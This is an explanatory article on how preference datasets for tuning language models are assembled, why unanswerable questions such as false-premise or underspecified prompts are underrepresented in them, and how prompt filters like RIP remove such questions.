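# Which prompts end up in preference datasets, and why unanswerable questions are underrepresented

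## What is a preference dataset, and which questions count as unanswerable?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to a language model, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Developers use these datasets to tune chatbots. A model trained only on web text can continue a passage plausibly, and training on the comparisons makes it more likely to produce responses that people, or other models used in their place, judge to be better.

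Some prompts have no definite answer that anyone could properly give, because the question may rest on a mistake, leave out a necessary detail or concern something nobody has found out. A good response then withholds a definite answer, which researchers call abstention. Models often answer anyway, and one suspected cause is a shortage of unanswerable questions in the data that developers tune them on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark of abstention, suggests this shortage as a possible explanation for one of its results but does not test it.

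Their introduction gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for prednisone, a steroid, at 5 mg/kg and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog would get 150 mg.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Suppose a developer collects the dog question, either from a paid annotator who chats with the model or from an ordinary user of an app. The model has usually already been trained to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then generates two responses, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. One might say to give 50 mg, while the other might explain the multiplication and ask what the dog weighs.

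An annotator compares the two. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while an early one at Anthropic had eight points and so didn't allow ties. Training generally uses only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both responses to the dog question name a dose, the annotator can still prefer one, perhaps for its clearer layout, and the dataset then marks a guess as the better response.

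The annotator may also be a model. Lambert reports that a strong model rates the responses in most of the popular datasets for direct preference optimization (DPO, explained below). The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used a simpler method, taking the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. The mix of human and model labels used for the latest commercial models is not public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

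The label can then do its work in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

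Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

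The first term is the average score over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, begins with the best possible model $\pi^*$ for the objective above and solves for the reward that would produce it:

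$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but the probabilities that the language model assigns to each response. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

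and reducing it widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, relative to where the model started.

Both methods average over the prompts in the dataset, so if a kind of unanswerable question is absent, the model's behaviour on it has to carry over from other prompts or from earlier training. Both also learn from the contrast between the two responses in a pair. If both responses give a dose for the dog, the pair provides no direct evidence about whether asking for her weight would have been better. A reward model will still score a response that asks for her weight, but only by extrapolating from comparisons on other prompts.

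Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts its final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This sometimes repeats for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. RLVR is the main method used to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, although their developers still use a good deal of RLHF as well. The dog question does not fit this scheme as it stands, because it has no correct number to check against. Unless someone writes a check that accepts a request for the dog's weight, that request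 gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong dose.

### Three places where abstention can drop out

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities. With $p$ for the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the responses and $y$ for the label,

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

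The equation is the chain rule of probability. It is useful because each factor corresponds to a separate step, usually handled by different people or models, and abstention can be lost at any step. The dog question may never enter the pool of prompts. If it does, both responses may name a dose. Or one response may ask for the dog's weight, and the annotator may prefer the other.

Movva and colleagues call a feature "measurable" in a dataset if it varies between the two responses, and "expressed" if it also predicts the label. In their example, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values if every pair contains two secular responses or two traditional ones. Similarly, a dataset with thousands of unanswerable questions cannot measure a preference for abstaining if the model that writes the responses never abstains.

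Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 have an unanswerable prompt. In 200 of those, exactly one response abstains, and annotators choose it 80 times. That gives 80 pairs in favour of abstaining and 120 against. Doubling the number of unanswerable prompts, with nothing else changed, would give 160 in favour and 240 against, so the extra prompts would mostly reinforce answering. A shortage of unanswerable prompts is therefore only one possible explanation for a model that rarely abstains, and adding more helps only if some pairs contrast an abstention with an answer and annotators usually choose the abstention.

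The label step works differently in datasets like the one for Olmo 3, where the larger model's response is the chosen one by design. A pair in these datasets favours abstention only if the larger model abstains and the smaller one does not.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues built their benchmark from 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six scenarios. The examples below come from their paper, and some are slightly shortened.

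| Kind | Why no definite answer is warranted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question takes something untrue for granted | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ends | What is the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? |
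| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a necessary detail | A college counsellor was advising Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means to ask | When is the last time we missed the NCAA tournament? |

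The dog question best fits the underspecified context category, because the request is clear but a fact about the dog is missing. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues made such questions from existing test problems by deleting everything before the final sentence. One resulting question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the ladder's length and the speed of its foot are not given.

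They describe their six scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and deciding what to include took some judgement. They left out one set of questions whose answer depends on the date, because such questions usually have several right answers. They also left out hypothetical questions, because a user who asks about an imaginary case may well want speculation. But they included a request to translate an audio file, put to a model that handles only text, under "answer unknown". Whether stale questions count as unanswerable depends on the model's tools. The correct answers to the stale questions in the test set changed between the October and December 2024 versions of a question list, and a model with web search could look them up. Any estimate of how many unanswerable questions a dataset contains will depend on choices like these.

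None of the six covers a question that has an answer which a particular model does not reliably know, such as the birthplace of a minor official. Researchers often describe such questions as beyond the model's knowledge boundary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorts items into those a model answers correctly, those it could in principle answer but gets wrong, and those it should not answer at all. Five small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, correctly answered between 28% and 42% of a sample of answerable questions. A larger model would answer many of the rest correctly, but no amount of knowledge would tell it the weight of an unknown dog. Because the boundary differs between models, counting the questions beyond it requires running the model on a dataset's prompts as well as reading them.

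Wagner's measurements suggest that the two problems also differ inside the model. He used a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The probabilities that models assigned to their own answers scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 on answerability. Much of that probably came from vocabulary, since a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false premises, the activation classifiers fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, and the models' answer probabilities were close to useless. A model that has learned to hold back when its confidence is low may therefore still accept a false premise.

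### Abstention, refusal and two related terms

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly than saying "I don't know". It includes asking for a missing detail, correcting a premise and giving a partial answer with its limits stated. In one example they present as appropriate abstention, a model asked about the most innovative inventor replied that the choice was subjective and then listed several candidates. For the question about the dog's dose, a response could give the formula, work out the dose for a 10 kg animal and ask for the actual weight. That response would count as abstention and would also be the most helpful one for the owner.

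Refusal means declining a request on grounds of safety or policy. A model that refuses to discuss doses of veterinary drugs will not answer the dog question even when told that she weighs 10 kg. A model that abstains should answer "50 mg" as soon as it has the weight; if it still does not answer, it is over-abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention more broadly, to include refusal. It lists three possible grounds: the question has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or the request or response conflicts with human values. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude the third, and dropped the safety portion of one of their source datasets for that reason. The narrower definition is better for studying training data, because a dataset can be full of refusals to help with crimes and contain hardly any requests for a missing detail.

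Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user's views or premises instead of being accurate, such as giving a year when asked when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*.

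## Where do the prompts come from, and how many of them are unanswerable?

Developers get prompts for preference datasets mainly by paying annotators to write them, taking them from logs of real conversations, reusing other researchers' published question sets, or having a language model write them. Most datasets mix several of these sources. The choice affects how many unanswerable questions end up in the data, because people who need an answer ask differently from people paid to invent a question. A worried owner asking what dose to give a sick dog can easily forget to mention its weight, which is needed to answer the question, whereas an annotator inventing the same question would probably include it.

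*Know Your Limits* reports figures for two collections that suggest how large this effect can be, although neither collection is a preference dataset. In both, one annotator asked another a series of questions about a passage. In CoQA (2019), the questioners could read the passage as they wrote, and about 1.3% of their questions had no answer in it. In QuAC (2018), they could not read the passage, and the figure was 20%.

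### InstructGPT's customers and contractors

OpenAI described the prompts for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, in more detail than most commercial laboratories now describe theirs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors had to write the first prompts because customers of the earlier GPT-3 models seldom submitted anything phrased as an instruction. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, which the contractors tried to keep varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, and a third kind matched uses that people had described when applying for access to the models.

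After these prompts helped produce a first model, OpenAI collected prompts that customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. It took at most 200 prompts from each user and none from customers' finished products. The reward model's training set contained 6,623 prompts from contractors and 26,584 from customers, or 80% from customers. The later reinforcement-learning stage used only customers' prompts.

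People trying out the Playground mostly wanted it to write something. Contractors labeled 45.6% of the prompts as generation, such as writing a short story, and 11.2% as brainstorming. Only 15% were questions (12.4% open questions and 2.6% questions about a text the customer had pasted in).

Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI asked them to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear, and generally to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do. The first rule probably removed some questions with unclear intent. The second could have removed technical questions of any kind, including those with a false premise that only an expert would notice.

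Many unclear prompts remained despite the skip rules. Contractors tagged 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, which would be about 2,600 prompts if the tag covered the whole set. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the share was 5.1% for training and 6.4% for validation. Contractors also marked 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear in intent, a separate tag that they did not use on the training data. OpenAI changed its tags during the project, so not every prompt received every tag. An ambiguous prompt can also be answerable, since a model can write a good story from a vague request.

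Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT went along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained them and it did not generalise well to those that did. When they asked the largest model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that there were many theories, one being that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They thought that adversarial data collection, in which annotators look for prompts that make the model fail, could greatly reduce the problem. They did not test either idea.

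The skip rules are unlikely to have caused this shortage. The question about socks is clear, and nobody needs special training to see what is wrong with it. A simpler explanation is that customers rarely asked questions at all.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the shortage is not a complete explanation. GPT-3 also accepted the premise before this tuning, writing that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, so the tuning failed to remove an existing behaviour. InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though both were very rare in the tuning data, which was about 96% English. If rarity alone stopped a behaviour from carrying over, InstructGPT should have failed at these tasks too. One possible difference is that GPT-3 could already do both with careful prompting, so tuning only had to make an existing ability easier to use.

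### Crowdworkers and ordinary users

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, another dataset from 2022, crowdworkers played the part of users and picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request for themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets visitors enter their own prompts and vote on two responses, usually from different models.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy from Meta, compared HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and used a Gemini model to find users' claims and judge whether each was valid. HH-RLHF had 18,060 usable examples with at least one claim, and Chatbot Arena had 12,759. Valid claims made up a larger share in HH-RLHF, while invalid ones were more common in Chatbot Arena, which also had many more users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement.

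This fits the idea that people bring more mistaken beliefs to their own questions than to questions they write for pay. But it is only indirect evidence, because a prompt can state something false without asking a question that depends on it, and the two datasets differ in much besides who wrote the prompts. The comparison also leaves out every prompt without a claim, so it can't give the share of false premises in either dataset as a whole.

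A dataset's purpose also affects which prompts it contains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined Community Alignment, which was built with annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Moral or interpersonal claims appeared in 30.2% of its usable examples, compared with 12.6% in HH-RLHF and 18.1% in Chatbot Arena. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37.0%, compared with 13.3% and 9.8% in the other two. Many questions on these subjects have no single right answer, so a project designed to collect disagreements over values will probably get more subjective questions than one in which people ask for help with everyday tasks.

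### Reused question sets

Taking prompts from published collections costs little, and a developer can deliberately pick collections that contain unanswerable questions. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a dataset that many open models have since used. The dataset contains 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 rated four responses to each. To cover truthfulness, it includes all of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and the training set of FalseQA, which pairs false-premise questions with matching ordinary ones.

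*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the number of prompts from each source:

| Source | Prompts | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | 32.7% | Older language-processing tasks, rewritten as instructions |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 31.2% | Conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 15.6% | Instructions that ChatGPT rewrote from simpler ones |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 15.5% | Conversations in which a model wrote both sides |
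| FalseQA | 2,339 | 3.7% | Questions written with and without false premises |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 1.3% | Questions about common misconceptions |

The 3.7% overstates the share of false-premise questions. According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), only half of FalseQA's questions have a false premise, and the rest are answerable questions built on the same templates. If FalseQA's training set has the same split, it contributes about 1,170 false-premise questions to UltraFeedback, or 1.8% of its prompts. TruthfulQA adds few unanswerable questions because most questions about a misconception have a correct answer. For example, the correct answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack is no.

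This 1.8% is a minimum, since ShareGPT users must also have asked some questions with false premises. Even so, one of the best-known open preference datasets includes more than a thousand such questions by design. The comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that the choice of prompt sources matters. Training on one UltraFeedback source at a time gave noticeably different results, while the strength of the models that wrote the responses made relatively little difference.

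### Prompts that models write

A model can produce prompts much faster than people can. Among the widely used instruction sets listed in *Chasing Random* (2024), Dolly has 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, while Alpaca has 52,000 generated by a model, and Evol-Instruct has 196,000 that ChatGPT made by modifying existing instructions. The developers choose the examples the model starts from and tell it what to change. If neither the examples nor the requested changes involve missing details or false premises, the model is unlikely to add any.

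It may still do so by accident. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), researchers gave a model an answer and asked it to write a matching question. In one setting, nearly 60% of GPT-4's failed questions were unanswerable, usually because they lacked some information or rested on a false premise. That figure covers only an older model's failures on an unusual task, so it doesn't show how often today's models write unanswerable prompts. But it does show that a developer should not assume every generated question has an answer.

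Developers can also ask models directly for unanswerable questions. Cancer-Myth, a recent medical benchmark, used a model to turn 994 myths about cancer into patients' questions, which physicians then checked, leaving 583 questions with false premises. In one, someone whose nephew has retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, asks about guide dogs for children it blinds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly generated 3,298 messages meant to get a model to agree when it should not. Both sets are for testing, but developers could use the same methods to make training prompts. The number of unanswerable questions in model-written data therefore depends largely on whether developers ask for them.

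### How recent open models combine the sources

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open model whose preference data came mainly from prompts that its developers had already used for supervised fine-tuning. They then tried adding other sources, including prompts that a model wrote to suit an invented persona and prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. One of the final mixes contained 82,783 WildChat prompts that they had not used before and about 28,000 other WildChat prompts.

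They chose the mix with the best average score on a set of development tests, paying particular attention to precise instruction following, mathematics and general chat. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the developers began with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and measured the effect of removing or adding prompts of a given type. Adding more code prompts unexpectedly lowered the scores on code. Their pool included part of UltraFeedback, so it may contain some of the FalseQA questions.

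They also limited WildChat to 35% of the mix, joking in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." WildChat is where one would expect to find questions from people who left something out or misunderstood the subject, so the cap reduces the number of these questions along with the prompts the developers disliked.

Developers who choose prompts by their effect on test scores will keep a source of unanswerable questions only if it improves something the tests measure. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on UltraFeedback, tested on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and compared the types of task in each. Nothing in MT-Bench directly resembled the questions in FalseQA, but the paper kept them on the grounds that the common sense they require might carry over to the benchmark's reasoning questions. A developer less optimistic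 about this could reasonably have dropped FalseQA.

### A published audit

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) is the closest thing to an audit of open preference data. It examined five DPO datasets, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label every prompt by task type, difficulty and quality. Requests for information were the largest group in each of the four general datasets, making up 49% of UltraFeedback, 51% of HelpSteer, 38% of the Tülu data and 37% of a mixture called ORPO. The fifth dataset contained only code.

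In four of the five datasets, the Llama model rated more than 75% of prompts as good or excellent. In HelpSteer, the fifth, it rated 35% as average, poor or very poor. Djuhera and colleagues take the low ratings as a sign that these prompts lacked context or left the user's intent unclear. If so, HelpSteer may contain many questions for which the best response would be to ask for more detail.

The ratings can't replace a count of unanswerable prompts, however. A prompt can be poor because of bad grammar or a trivial subject and still have an answer. A clear question about when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* could get a high rating despite its false premise. An audit would require checking whether each prompt warrants a definite answer, which the Llama labels do not cover.

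### How often real questions are unanswerable

Whether these datasets have too few unanswerable questions depends partly on how often people ask them. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) provides the most thorough count of false premises, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most popular reply and decided whether the reply identified a false premise (also called a false presupposition). A third annotator settled disagreements.

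They found a false presupposition in 2,202 of 8,466 questions, or 26%. Few were as obvious as the one about socks. One person asked how power plants store electric current, but power plants don't store it. Another asked why people can't reproduce Roman concrete with modern technology, when the problem was that the recipe had been lost. In a sample of 50, 22% assumed that something had a property it lacked, and another 22% assumed a false connection between facts, often without stating it. The false assumptions in much of FalseQA are easier to spot. A typical question might ask for reasons why drinking water causes cancer. A model could learn to reject questions like that and still miss the mistakes people make when they ask real questions.

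The 26% depends on what counts as a mistake. Xu and colleagues (2022) found false presuppositions in only 10% of questions from the same forum. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to replies that reject a presupposition only in part, which Xu and colleagues did not count. Xu and colleagues then left the affected questions out of their dataset.

The number of unanswerable questions in a dataset also depends on which kind you count. Fewer than 5% of questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, have a false presupposition as CREPE defines it. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because the collection's makers had filtered it heavily. Yet *Know Your Limits* lists over half of the questions in a version of the same collection as ambiguous.

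For chatbots, the best recent figure comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026). They drew messages ending in a question mark from WildChat and labelled them by hand until they had 100 usable questions. About 13 had a false presupposition. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The labels are also uncertain, because a second annotator disagreed with the first on 15% of the questions, which is more than the share found to have a false presupposition.

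The estimate may also be low for specialised subjects. Wang and colleagues discarded questions they could not judge without expert knowledge, and note that people asking about medicine or law may make more false assumptions because they know less about the subject.

Missing details seem to be far more common. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model labelled more than 75% of 500 WildChat prompts as underspecified. About the same proportion had more than one valid answer. A model probably has no reason to abstain on most of the underspecified prompts. For example, a request for cat names lacks details but has countless good answers, and asking about the cat first would only annoy the owner. The dog owner's question also lacks a detail, but a guess there could be dangerous. The 75% figure includes both kinds of prompt.

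### Comparing datasets with real use

The available shares are not directly comparable, because researchers used different definitions and counted different things:

| Kind | What they counted | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | All UltraFeedback prompts | At least 1.8% | Estimate from FalseQA alone |
| False premise | WildChat questions | About 13% | Hand labels by Wang and colleagues |
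| False premise | Reddit questions | 26% | Annotators' labels for Yu and colleagues |
| False premise | Google searches in Natural Questions | Under 5% | Estimate by Yu and colleagues |
| Ambiguous | InstructGPT reward-model training prompts | 7.9% | OpenAI contractors' tags |
| Unclear intent | InstructGPT test prompts | 7.9% | OpenAI contractors' tags |
| Ambiguous | Google searches in a version of Natural Questions | Over 50% | *Know Your Limits* |
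| Underspecified | WildChat prompts | Over 75% | A model's labels in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* |
| Low quality, perhaps underspecified | HelpSteer prompts | 35% | A model's ratings for Djuhera and colleagues |

None of these figures covers questions whose answers are unknown, out of date, a matter of opinion or beyond a particular model's knowledge.

Only false premises allow even a rough comparison between a preference dataset and real use. The first step is to put the shares on the same footing, since 13% of questions is a much smaller share of all prompts. For a dataset with several sources, the overall share $s$ is

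$$s = \sum_i w_i\, q_i\, f_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of prompts from source $i$, $q_i$ is the fraction of those that are questions, and $f_i$ is the fraction of the questions with a false premise.

About half of what people send to ChatGPT asks for information or advice, according to Chatterji and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026). If 13% of these requests have a false premise, such requests make up 6.5% of all prompts. In InstructGPT's data only 15% of prompts were questions, so the same rate gives about 2%, or 650 prompts in the reward model's training set. This agrees with the impression in the InstructGPT paper that there were few. Still, 650 prompts would have produced at least 3,900 comparisons, because each had at least four responses, which form six pairs. These comparisons would have helped only where contractors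 preferred a response that corrected the premise.

UltraFeedback falls in between. FalseQA contributes 1.8%, and ShareGPT would add another 2% if its users ask questions like those in other chat logs, which makes the total just under 4%. Given the uncertainty in the 13%, the plausible range is about 3% to 5% for UltraFeedback and 4% to 10% for real use. False premises are therefore probably underrepresented in UltraFeedback, but by a factor of about two at most. The estimate would change if people share unusual conversations on ShareGPT, or if the remaining sources, assumed here to contain no false premises, do contain some.

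A dataset's share of false-premise questions could sensibly differ from their share in real use. A model might need more of them to learn to correct a premise, or fewer if the behaviour carries over easily from other prompts. Too many could also do harm. Wang and colleagues found that methods for catching false premises often made models reject true ones. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash got the top mark for 29% of false-premise questions when it just answered, and for 92% when it first had to check for false assumptions. But on ordinary questions, the check cut its share of top marks from 100% to 5%. Based on their marks, which run from 1 to 5, the check would improve the average only if more than about 60% of questions had a false premise, which is far above any measured share among natural questions.

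### What laboratories do not publish

This evidence covers only open datasets and one commercial model from 2022. Djuhera and colleagues note that the developers of most leading models do not disclose their preference data. Outsiders therefore don't know how many unanswerable questions OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now use, where the prompts come from, or which ones annotators may skip.

Companies with popular chatbots have a huge supply of real questions, including many with missing details or false premises. They can also pay specialists to write more, or generate more with models. Any of these companies could train on far more unanswerable questions than UltraFeedback contains, or could remove nearly all of them before training. We can't tell which from a model's behaviour, because a model that accepts a false premise may have been trained on thousands of similar questions paired with responses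 that accepted false premises too.

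## Which filters remove unanswerable questions?

Developers rarely train on every prompt they collect. They remove prompts that seem unclear, that annotators can't agree about or that have no checkable answer, and an unanswerable question can fit any of these descriptions. A few developers say they remove unanswerable questions. For most filters, one has to infer from the rules whether they would remove a question like the one about the dog's dose.

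### Rules for prompts that models write

The simplest filter is an instruction to the model that writes the prompts. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the full prompt a Stanford team gave GPT-3 to generate Alpaca's 52,000 examples. One of its rules is that a GPT model "should be able to complete the instruction". The tasks to avoid include making pictures or sound, waking the user at 5 p.m. and setting a reminder.

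This rule deliberately excludes one kind of unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a request to translate an audio file as unanswerable for a text-only model, and GPT-3 was instructed not to write tasks of that sort. The rule does not mention false premises or missing details. Another rule probably affects the dog question, because it requires realistic, specific data in each task, and a model that followed it would tend to state the dog's weight. Both rules had an effect only to the extent that GPT-3 followed them.

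Alpaca's examples were for supervised fine-tuning, but developers generate prompts for preference data in much the same way. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) enforced a similar rule by deleting model-written prompts that contained keywords such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since a text-only model usually can't handle such prompts. This filter would also delete an answerable question about how to read a bar graph.

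Some filters go further and require a precise answer. *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes model-written tasks for training models that handle images. A language model classifies each task, and the developers discard those it labels "open", such as requests for background information, because they consider them ambiguous. Questions that nobody can answer precisely could easily get the same label, although the paper does not single them out.

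### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

Prompts from real users are harder to control, so developers filter them afterwards. Yu, Yuan and colleagues at Meta developed Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method for judging prompts by the responses they produce. They expected unclear or ambiguous prompts to produce worse responses, and also more varied ones, because there are different ways to fill in what the user left out.

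They started with 190,000 English prompts from WildChat and used 20,000 of them in their main experiment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, $y_c$, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, $y_r$. RIP then kept a prompt $x$ only if it met three conditions:

$$r(x,y_r) \ge 0.126, \qquad \mathrm{len}(y_r) \ge 1878, \qquad r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) \le 0.042$$

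The rejected response had to be fairly good and fairly long, and the chosen response could not be much better than it. Length was probably measured in characters, which would make the minimum about 300 words. Each threshold is the median of its measure, so each condition alone would remove about half of the prompts. Together they removed 77% and left 4,538.

Training on this smaller set with DPO gave better results than training on all 20,000 prompts. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three tests in which a model rates responses to varied requests. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for response length.

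| Model and source of prompts | Filter | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | Reward and length of rejected response | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | All three conditions | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | None | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
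| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | All three conditions | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | None | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | Length of rejected response | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

None of these tests is designed to measure abstention. A model that started guessing more often could improve on all three if the judge rated its guesses highly.

### What RIP removes

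To see which prompts RIP removed, Yu, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model rate the quality of a large sample. The share that both models rated as poor fell from 22.9% before filtering to 8.9% after. If these figures hold for all 20,000 prompts, RIP removed about 91% of the poor prompts and about 73% of the others, so most of the prompts it removed had not been rated poor by both models.

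They also looked at groups of similar prompts that RIP had mostly removed. One contained 804 fragments of film-style scripts with no instruction, and another contained 279 prompts that were mostly story excerpts. In both cases the user might have wanted a continuation, a summary or an edit. Other deleted prompts were code with no request attached, or phrases such as "alignment in excel vb.net". These all fit the underspecified intent category, so RIP's removal of such prompts is documented. Asking what the user wanted would often have been the best response.

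Another group of 646 prompts was clear. The users wanted a brief reply to a message and wrote "VERY SHORT". About 90% of the rejected responses in this group fell in the lowest quarter for length. The length condition therefore removes questions whose correct answers are short, including many that have definite answers. It would probably remove both "When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*?", because correcting the mistake takes one sentence, and "When did Mark Twain write *Tom Sawyer*?", because the answer is just as short. RIP may therefore delete many false-premise questions without lowering their share of the remaining questions.

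For the dog question, suppose that "What does she weigh?" gets the lowest score of the 64 responses and a confident guess gets the highest. The rejected response is then about 20 characters long, so RIP deletes the prompt. Even if the model asks for the weight in only 5% of its responses, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 does.

If the reward model gives its highest score to a response that asks for the weight and its lowest to a long guess, the prompt passes RIP's length condition. RIP still deletes the prompt if the two scores differ by more than 0.042. This deletion becomes more likely as the reward model gets better at scoring dangerous guesses low.

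Deleting the pair could help if the request for the weight was the rejected response, because the pair would have taught the model not to ask. If the request was the chosen response, deletion removes a useful training example. The prompt could also pass the filters if every response is long and gives a dose and the scores are close, but the pair would then only reward one guess over another.

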